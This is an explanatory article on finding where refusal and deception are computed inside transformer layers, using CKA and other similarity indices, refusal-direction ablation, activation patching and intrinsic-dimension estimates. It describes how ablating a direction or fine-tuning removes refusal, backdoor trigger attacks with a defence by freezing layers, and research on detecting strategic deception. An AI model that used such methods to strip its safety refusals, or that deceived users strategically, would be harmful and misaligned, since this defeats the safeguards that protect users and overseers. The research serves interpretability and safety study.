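# Locating Where Safety Behaviours Are Computed from the Geometry of a Network's Layers

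## Layers, activations and the behaviours to be located

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list to the next layer. The last list becomes the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. Researchers can record the numbers at every layer. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in space, so a few thousand inputs produce a cloud of points at each layer, with one point per input. The shape of that cloud changes from layer to layer.

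Some researchers hope these shapes can show the layers at which a language model comes to refuse a harmful request or deceive its user. This would tell developers which layers to monitor, where to adjust the model's behaviour, and perhaps which layers to shield from later training.

### Vectors, layers and point clouds

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four. Each token then gets a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps. The attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, never later ones. The second step, a small network known as a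 multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. With hᵢ for the vector at token i:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h′ᵢ + MLP(h′ᵢ)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

The vector at a given layer and token is an activation, or representation. The residual stream is the running vector at one token position, equal to the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, in which whatever one layer writes stays until a later layer removes it. This makes it harder to locate where a behaviour is computed. If the activations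 at layer 20 show that a request is harmful, layer 20 may have computed that, or layer 6 may have computed it and the layers in between left the result unchanged.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In the smallest version, each patch has a vector of 768 numbers, which passes through 12 layers. The network also has one extra token that corresponds to no patch, and the final vector at that token represents the whole image. In older convolutional networks, each layer slides small filters across the image and produces a grid of values, which an analyst can flatten into a vector. The length of that vector varies from layer to layer, so a measure that compares layers has to work across spaces of different dimensions.

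To get a point cloud, an analyst runs many inputs through the network and keeps one vector per input at each layer. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did this with 90,000 photographs and Image GPT, a transformer that processes images as sequences of coloured pixels. They averaged the token vectors of each image to get 90,000 points at every layer. They then plotted their measurements against relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. A curve of one measurement across the layers is called a layer profile. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5, so one can overlay the profiles of small and large models. However, two models do not necessarily do the same work at the same relative depth.

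### Choosing a token position

Each layer produces one vector per token, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 vectors. An analyst who wants one point per prompt must therefore choose a layer and either pick a token position or average over several.

The conventional choice of position is the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the only position in the prompt with access to all of it. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position. In a chat model, the last token usually comes from the template that chat software wraps around the user's text, which ends with tokens marking the start of the model's turn.

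Activations read a few tokens apart in the same prompt can show different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when only the closing template tokens were removed. They then examined harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted. At the last instruction token, the activations for these requests lay near those for harmful requests the model had refused. At the last prompt token, they lay near those for harmless requests it had accepted. The activations were therefore grouped by harmfulness at the earlier position and by whether the model was about to refuse at the later one.

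Averaging activations over all tokens avoids having to choose a token position and works for inputs of any length, but it mixes positions that may hold different information. Deception appears in what a model writes, so the response tokens are a natural place to look for it.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and that chain can affect whether they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers for each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome much more predictable in all four models tested, so the prompt alone did not determine whether a model would refuse. In one model, the chain's opening sentence could be enough to decide the outcome. The model always refused when the chain began with "someone is asking me how to" commit identity theft, but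 almost always complied when it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it. For prompts like this one, an analyst who examines only the last prompt token will miss the later computation that decides whether the model refuses.

### Refusal and deception

Refusal means declining to do what the user asks. Safety training links it to recognising that a request is harmful, so the two are easy to confuse. But a model may comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless.

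Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding vectors to a model's activations while it ran. One vector, measured at the last instruction token, pointed from harmless towards harmful requests. The other pointed from acceptance towards refusal. Adding either one could make the model refuse harmless requests. Their conference slides give a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two vectors in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. To separate the vectors' effects, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. The model answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness vector changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No".

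"No" is a refusal-like word, and a reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers replied that they named the refusal vector for its function, and that it may work in a rather shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. The experiment is good evidence that the two vectors do different things, but weaker evidence about what the refusal vector represents.

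Deception is harder to define. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises a standard philosophical view, in which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, while lying means making a false statement that one does not believe. One can deceive without lying, for instance by leaving something out. A language model can also state a falsehood by mistake, or state something it represents as false without aiming to mislead, as when it plays a character.

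Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else. Smith and colleagues consider a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice to be like the opossum. They want a detector to catch only the poker player's kind of deception, and the way to establish it is to vary what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes.

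A single transcript cannot show whether a model chose to mislead because of the benefit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a program that flips two coins. The first decides whether the program says it will trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this. One run in four combines the trade with concealment, though nothing in the program favours concealment for its effect on anyone. The paper proposes comparing two kinds of false report, which are denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and confessing to a trade that never took place, which gains nothing. If a model favours only the first kind, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading affects its choice.

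Researchers define deception differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour as separate quantities and requires both. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intention and covers only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model makes while believing them false. Knowing falsehoods are easier to label, and they suit linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from one layer's activations. But a layer that separates true statements from knowingly false ones has been linked only to falsehood, and linking it to intent needs separate evidence.

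### The refusal direction

The best-known attempt to find refusal inside a model uses very little mathematics. Take the activations at one layer and token position for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This "difference in means" is the refusal direction at that layer and position. Steering adds it to an activation h as the model runs, with a number α setting the strength:

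h → h + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along r, after rescaling r to unit length:

h → h − (h·r)r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Both operations change only the component of h along r.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these operations to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For each model, they then used a smaller set of prompts to choose the candidate whose ablation suppressed refusal most, among those that induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts when ablated.

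The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the chosen direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Ablation barely affected most general abilities, but it lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction "mediates" refusal, meaning that removing it disables refusal and adding it is enough to produce refusal.

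Results like these depend on how one counts refusals. The team searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and used a second model to judge whether the content was unsafe. One altered model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful reply. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that phrase matching and a safety classifier disagreed on about a tenth of roughly 91,000 replies to harmful prompts.

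The experiment gives limited evidence about which layers matter to refusal. The selected direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, relative depths of about 0.26 and 0.78. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of each network from the search to avoid directions that simply block particular output words. They also ablated the direction at all layers and token positions at once, which shows that it matters to refusal but not at which layer.

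Later researchers have chosen the layer in other ways. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-8B with a direction from layer 16 but ablated a direction taken from layer 12 at a different token. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes its directions from fixed relative depths of 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75.

The 2024 result is now best treated as an early finding that later work has revised. The paper itself warned that "refusal direction" was a functional label and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger". Researchers have since found several refusal directions, including those reported by Joad and colleagues and the cones of directions described in the review of the field in *Minionese* (2026). Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation worked less reliably in reasoning models and typically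 reduced performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

### Activation patching and the logit lens

Activation patching, another recurring tool in this literature, replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The analyst runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. In practice, researchers repeat the swap across many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

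The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts only on the final layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). A refinement, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a learned correction. The readings are approximate because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

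### Three meanings of "where"

When researchers say a behaviour is located at a layer, they can mean any of three things. A behaviour is readable at a layer if a probe, a logit lens or a measurement of the point cloud can recover it from the activations there. It is controllable at a layer if steering, ablation or patching there changes what the model does. The third meaning is that a change or protection at that layer survives further pressure, such as more training on harmful examples by someone who knows which layers the defender has protected.

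Locating a behaviour in one sense does not guarantee locating it in another. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, reports "near-perfect internal representations" but a failure to correct the model's errors. Lee and colleagues tested all three senses on the same models, after fine-tuning on harmful examples had destroyed refusal. A probe could still tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and patching in activations from the original model at a certain depth restored refusal. But when they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning with a hundred harmful examples, refusal again fell to nearly zero.

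## How similar one layer's representations are to another's

If a layer computes whether a request is harmful, the point cloud of representations after that layer should differ from the one before it. This suggests searching for such layers by measuring how similar each layer's representations are to those of nearby layers and looking for a sudden drop. The search needs only a set of inputs, without labels or examples of refusal or deception.

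A similarity index expresses the similarity between two layers' representations as a number. It compares two tables of activations, X and Y, recorded on the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The common indices use different definitions of a difference, so the choice of index can change what an analyst finds.

### Cosine, CCA, CKA and shared neighbours

Cosine similarity compares the vectors that two layers hold for the same input. Angular distance expresses this similarity as an angle, arccos(cosine)/π. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 and an angular distance of about 0.09. Both measures need vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same coordinates, so they suit the residual stream. Stretching either vector or applying the same rotation to both layers leaves the scores unchanged. Rotating only one layer changes them,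 even though the rotation destroys no information.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Any invertible linear transformation of either layer, including uneven stretching, leaves the score unchanged. This is too permissive when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that an index with this property gives every such layer the same score, barring degenerate cases. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so an experiment with a thousand prompts would have this problem. Two variants modify CCA. SVCCA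 discards low-variance directions before running it, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inputs with other inputs. For each layer, one computes the dot product between every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table called a Gram matrix, and then measures how well the two tables agree. If every column of X and Y has mean zero, linear CKA is

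CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either cloud leaves it unchanged, but stretching a cloud along one direction does not. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of closeness, which can give nearby points more weight. Kornblith and colleagues found that these gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later researchers have used the linear version.

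Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie close together in each layer. For each input, one lists the k nearest other inputs in each layer and computes the fraction that the two lists share. The overlap is the average of this fraction over all inputs. Squaring every distance would not change the lists. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA but counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

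| Index | What it compares | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, angular distance | The two vectors for each input | Rescaling a vector; applying one rotation to both layers |
| CCA | The best-correlated directions | Any invertible linear transformation of either layer |
| SVCCA | The best-correlated directions among those with high variance | Rotation and uniform scaling; other invertible transformations only if the same directions survive the cut |
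| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling of either layer |
| Neighbour overlap | Each input's k nearest inputs | Anything that preserves those lists |

### A small feature beside a large one

Take four requests, two about chemistry and two about cooking, with one harmful request in each pair. Feature a records the topic and feature b records harmfulness:

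a = (1, 1, −1, −1)

b = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Both a and b average zero, and their dot product is zero. Suppose one layer represents only the topic, X = [a], and the next represents both, Y = [a, b]. Then YᵀX has entries 4 and 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16. The norms in the denominator are ‖XᵀX‖ = 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √32, or about 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71, so the addition of b is easy to notice.

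If the topic feature is instead ten times larger in both layers, then X = [10a] and Y = [10a, b]. The numerator becomes 400² = 160,000. The norms become 400 and √(400² + 4²), which is about 400.02, so CKA is about 0.99995. A probe could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly using the second layer but not at all using the first, yet this difference would be invisible on a plot of CKA across layers. CKA is symmetric, so the score would be the same if b were present in the first layer and absent from the second.

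This happens because CKA weights each direction in the cloud by its variance. A feature ten times as large has a hundred times the variance, and the formula squares the variances. In this example, b would have to reach half the size of the topic feature before CKA fell to 0.97. If b instead grew gradually from 0 to 10 in five equal steps, one per layer, every adjacent pair of layers would score above 0.97, although the first and last layers would score only 0.71.

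CCA does no better at distinguishing the two versions of the example, because its score is 1 in both. It averages over the directions of the narrower layer, X, and X's only direction has a perfect match in Y.

CKA shows the same weakness on trained networks. Removing low-variance directions from a network's activations can significantly reduce probe accuracy without much effect on CKA, according to a result from *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) cited in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022).

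Steering a layer can change a model's behaviour, but CKA between the steered and unsteered activations at that layer is exactly 1, the highest possible score. This is because steering shifts every activation at the layer by the same vector, which CKA removes when it subtracts the average activation.

### Depth patterns in vision models

CKA became popular after it passed a test that older indices failed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. The versions of CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA found it between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent of the time. In transformers, where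 all layers have the same width, every index did reasonably well and linear CKA had no special advantage.

The researchers also used CKA to find layers that contributed little. When they made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. CKA was useful here partly because a separate measurement confirmed what it suggested. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

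Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied larger ResNets, networks in which shortcut connections add the input of each group of layers to its output. They computed CKA between every pair of layers and plotted the results as a heatmap. When a network was wide or deep relative to the amount of training data, the heatmap showed a large square of high similarity covering many consecutive layers, which they called the block structure. Inside the block, probe accuracy barely improved from layer to layer, and they could delete some of the layers with little loss of accuracy. A single direction accounted for most of the variance in these layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the block.

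A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced that direction to a small group of images that produced far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an identical network with a different random start. Leaving out the most dominant 10 per cent of images made the block disappear in all three training runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

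Layer similarity follows a different pattern in Vision Transformers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that ResNet layers fell into distinct early and late stages, while Vision Transformer layers were much more alike from beginning to end. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a Vision Transformer's. Much of the uniformity came from shortcut connections, which create the residual stream. When the researchers trained Vision Transformers without these connections in one block, the layers before that block were not very similar to those after it. Yet removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by only about 4 per cent. A sharp break in similarity can therefore reflect the network's architecture, with only a modest effect on what the network can do.

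The Vision Transformer and the ResNet also differ during training. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer's representations at different points in training. The layers of the Vision Transformer changed at the same times, but those of the ResNet did not.

### "Critical layers" in language models

Language models are also transformers, so their adjacent layers should be similar, and any drop in similarity should stand out. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used such drops to predict, before fine-tuning, which layers it would affect most, in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*.

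Their method has two parts. First, they ran a set of prompts through the model and took the activation at the last token in each layer. They then averaged each layer's CKA with the two layers before it and the two after it. A low average marks a layer where the representation is changing quickly. Second, they fine-tuned the model, restored five consecutive layers to their earlier weights, and measured how much the test loss rose. A large rise means fine-tuning had made important changes to those layers.

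The researchers tested five chat or instruction-tuned models on five datasets of instructions, mathematics problems and quiz questions. The rank correlation between average CKA and loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, so the layers with the lowest CKA were usually the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. The ranking of layers was also fairly stable across datasets, so the researchers call the layers "data-oblivious". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the largest shifts were between layers 8 and 14 of 32, and little changed after layer 15.

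The relationship largely disappeared in the original Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat training, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. The method can make predictions before a new round of fine-tuning, but it seems to need a model that has already been fine-tuned.

To test whether the layers were useful, Liu and colleagues then trained only the five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the lowest average CKA and froze the others. Over roughly the first 50 steps, test loss fell faster than when they trained only the five layers with the highest CKA, and came close to the loss from training the whole model.

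They also tried freezing the low-CKA layers to protect a model against a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. The attack used 107 harmful instructions. Half ended with a trigger phrase and came with harmful answers, and the rest came with safe answers. After one pass through the data, GPT-4 rated the models' replies to a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that received the worst rating.

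| Model | Nothing frozen | Five highest-CKA layers frozen | Five lowest-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, trigger "SUDO" | 67.7 | 46.7 | 16.3 |

Freezing the low-CKA layers worked better in every case, but much of the benefit came from freezing any five layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the supposedly unimportant layers halved the attack's success.

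The comparison also does not show why freezing the chosen layers worked better. Llama-2-7B-Chat changes little after layer 15, so its five highest-CKA layers are probably in the second half of the network. The experiment may therefore show only that early and middle layers matter more than late ones for this attack, which one could learn without computing CKA. Freezing five random layers, or five from the middle, would help settle this. If low-CKA layers learn fastest, freezing them may also slow wanted learning. The backdoor tests measured only harmfulness, so they do not show how large this effect is.

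The attacker also followed a fixed procedure and did not adapt to the frozen layers. Refusal still collapsed in the freezing experiment by Lee and colleagues, which is a reason for caution.

The paper gives some evidence about what changes at these layers, but little of it concerns safety. The drops in CKA mostly followed the three directions of highest variance. Removing the top direction at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat mainly changed the format of its answers to quiz questions, for instance by dropping a stock opening. Removing the top three made the model explain the options one by one. The same edits at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. This suggests that the middle layers help determine how the model presents an answer, though much of the evidence comes from individual examples.

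### How the scores mislead

Small samples inflate CKA. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two different inputs is small, while the dot product of an input with itself is large. Each layer's Gram matrix therefore has large numbers along its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. These matching diagonals raise the CKA score even when the layers have little else in common.

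Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of unrelated random data. For two layers of the same width p and a sample of n inputs, it simplifies to

p / (p + n + 1)

With 8,192 dimensions and 200 inputs, this is 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same value on random data in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

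Debiased CKA fixes this by setting the diagonals to zero and applying a small correction. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and it reduced Tang and colleagues' 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions of CKA on recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at images. They compared the recordings with the layers of two vision networks, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling hardly changed the ordinary CKA scores, but the debiased scores fell to zero. On the correctly matched data, debiased CKA found slight similarity for one type of recording and none for the other.

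Liu and colleagues give the ordinary formula for CKA, and for two of their datasets they set aside only 300 test examples. With that many examples of random data in 4,096 dimensions, the formula above would give a score of about 0.93. Their scores are probably much less inflated than this, because real activations concentrate their variance in relatively few directions, and some pairs of layers in their heatmaps score far below 0.93. But inflation depends on how widely the variance spreads, so it can differ from layer to layer. The analysis is worth repeating with debiased CKA.

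Even after debiasing, a CKA of 0.7 means little unless we know what unrelated models score on the same prompts. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models with no shared ancestry on 200 questions, and the pairs' debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, still well above zero. At one layer, a small Qwen model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

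Outliers can raise or lower CKA. The dominant images in the block structure made many layers look alike. Davari and colleagues proved that a single point can also make two nearly identical clouds look different. If one of n points moves far enough away, CKA between the original cloud and the altered one falls to roughly 1/n times a factor that is usually small. They also showed that moving a whole class of points away from another class can make CKA very low without changing the boundary between them or the width of the gap, so the same linear classifier would work equally well on both versions.

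*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the similarity between two models often depended on the dataset. A varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a collection as large as ImageNet. Experiments on language models often use only a few hundred prompts.

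Finally, different indices can give different results for the same layers. If the earlier example has 200 requests each about chemistry and cooking, and a third, very small feature that varies from one request to the next, each request's ten nearest neighbours are at first the ten on the same topic with the closest values of that feature. Once harmfulness appears as b, the neighbours must also match on harmfulness, and only about five of the original ten remain. Neighbour overlap falls to about 0.5, while CKA stays at 0.99995. Conversely, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that changing all distances without changing their order preserves every neighbour list but can lower CKA.

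Neighbour overlap scores depend on sample size. If the number of neighbours, k, is fixed at ten, each input's neighbours lie closer to it in a larger sample, so the index measures similarity in finer detail and the score tends to fall. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore comparable only if k grows in proportion to the sample.

Shi and colleagues also describe a problem with searching over layers. To test whether larger models have more similar representations, earlier researchers took the highest similarity score among all pairs of layers. They then corrected for chance by pairing the inputs at random. In one family of language models, this correction turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues attribute the reversal to taking the maximum, whose chance level depends on the dimension of the representations. When they fixed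 the layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend. An analyst who picks the largest drop in a layer profile is also selecting an extreme value, so any test against chance should repeat the selection.

### What a drop in similarity locates

A drop in CKA between two layers shows that the high-variance structure of the activations has changed there, at one token position and for one set of inputs. Such a drop is a reasonable starting point for further experiments. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, researchers used one to find a layer where removing a few directions changed the form of the answers, but they could not tell what the layer was doing until they intervened on it.

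The absence of a drop in CKA is even less informative for safety behaviours, because refusal may depend on a direction that accounts for little of the variance across ordinary prompts, and the model may build up that direction over several layers. Adding up the changes between adjacent layers also does not give the total change, because CKA does not behave like a distance.

Choosing better prompts can help. If all the requests in the earlier example concerned chemistry, the topic feature would be constant and centring would remove it. If the first layer then contained only ordinary variation about as large as b, and the second layer added b, CKA would again be 0.71 and harmfulness would be easy to notice. This is one reason to compare similarity on harmful prompts with similarity on harmless ones when looking for refusal. However, the analyst must then decide in advance which property to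 look for, and not having to do so was the method's main attraction.

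## How intrinsic dimension changes across layers

Intrinsic dimension describes the point cloud at a single layer, whereas CKA compares two layers. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within the cloud. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates identify any point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. A language model's activations may have 4,096 entries each, but estimates of their intrinsic dimension are usually in the tens.

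Like CKA, intrinsic dimension can be measured without labels. A sharp rise or fall in the layer profile might mark a layer where the model does something new with its input. Almost every trained network that researchers have examined has such rises and falls, so the difficulty is interpreting them.

### The TwoNN estimator

The most widely used estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. Their ratio is μ = r₂/r₁.

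Suppose the cloud has dimension d and roughly constant density around a given point. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, (1/m)ᵈ. This is also the chance that μ exceeds m:

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The density of the points cancels out because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) starts instead from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The ratio R of two such volumes has the probability density 1/(1 + R)², and substituting R = μᵈ − 1 gives the same law.

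Differentiating gives the density of μ, which is dμ^−(d+1). For N points, treated as independent, the log-likelihood is

N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ

Its derivative with respect to d is zero when N/d = Σ ln μᵢ, so the estimate is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

For four points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262 and 0.405. They add up to 0.945, so the estimated dimension d is 4/0.945, or about 4.2. The standard error is roughly d/√N, where N is the number of points. Here that is about 2, so real analyses use thousands of points.

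Ratios near 1 indicate high dimension. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and only 1.07 in ten. At high dimensions, small errors in the ratios therefore change the estimate a lot, and finite samples make it too low. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) treats any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

### Scale and GRIDE

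The intrinsic dimension of activations depends on the scale at which it is measured. Similarly, a cable looks like a line from across a room and a surface up close, while under a microscope its roughness fills three dimensions. In activations, noise tends to dominate estimates at the smallest distances, while curvature and changes in density distort them at the largest.

TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension at the scale of the distances between nearest neighbours, which depends on how many points the sample contains. Ansuini and colleagues tested whether the estimate stayed stable as these distances increased by discarding random points.

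GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, lets the analyst choose the scale directly. It replaces r₂/r₁ with r₂ₖ/rₖ, the ratio of the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours. The density of this ratio is

d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant. With k = 1 this reduces to TwoNN. For larger k, a computer finds the d that maximises the likelihood. The analyst tries several values of k and looks for a range over which the estimate barely changes. The price is a stronger assumption, because the density must now be roughly constant out to the 2k-th neighbour.

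Neither estimator is well suited to finding a yes-or-no feature such as harmfulness. Suppose half the requests in a dataset are harmful, and a layer moves that half a long way in one direction. Each point's nearest neighbours are now on its own side of the gap, and their relative distances from it are about the same as before. The requests form two clouds, each with the same dimension as the original. A linear probe would separate the two perfectly, but the estimated dimension would hardly change.

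### Linear measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. The number of directions needed to account for, say, 90 per cent of the variance is an estimate of the cloud's dimension. This estimate treats the cloud as flat, so it can be too high when the cloud is curved. Points on a circle have intrinsic dimension 1 but need two principal components, and a curve that winds through hundreds of dimensions needs hundreds.

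Matrix entropy avoids choosing a cut-off. If σⱼ are the singular values of the table of activations, let pⱼ = σⱼ²/Σσ² be the share of the total squared size along direction j. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Effective rank converts the entropy H into a number of directions, exp(H), though some researchers compute it from the singular values without squaring them. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, even though the cloud still extends in four directions.

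The two kinds of measure can differ by a factor of ten. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to capture 90 per cent of the variance, while TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. They then generated random data with the same correlations but no curvature, and TwoNN's estimate was about a hundred times higher than for the network's activations. The activations therefore form a low-dimensional but strongly curved cloud.

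### Image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the estimates across categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell steadily towards the output.

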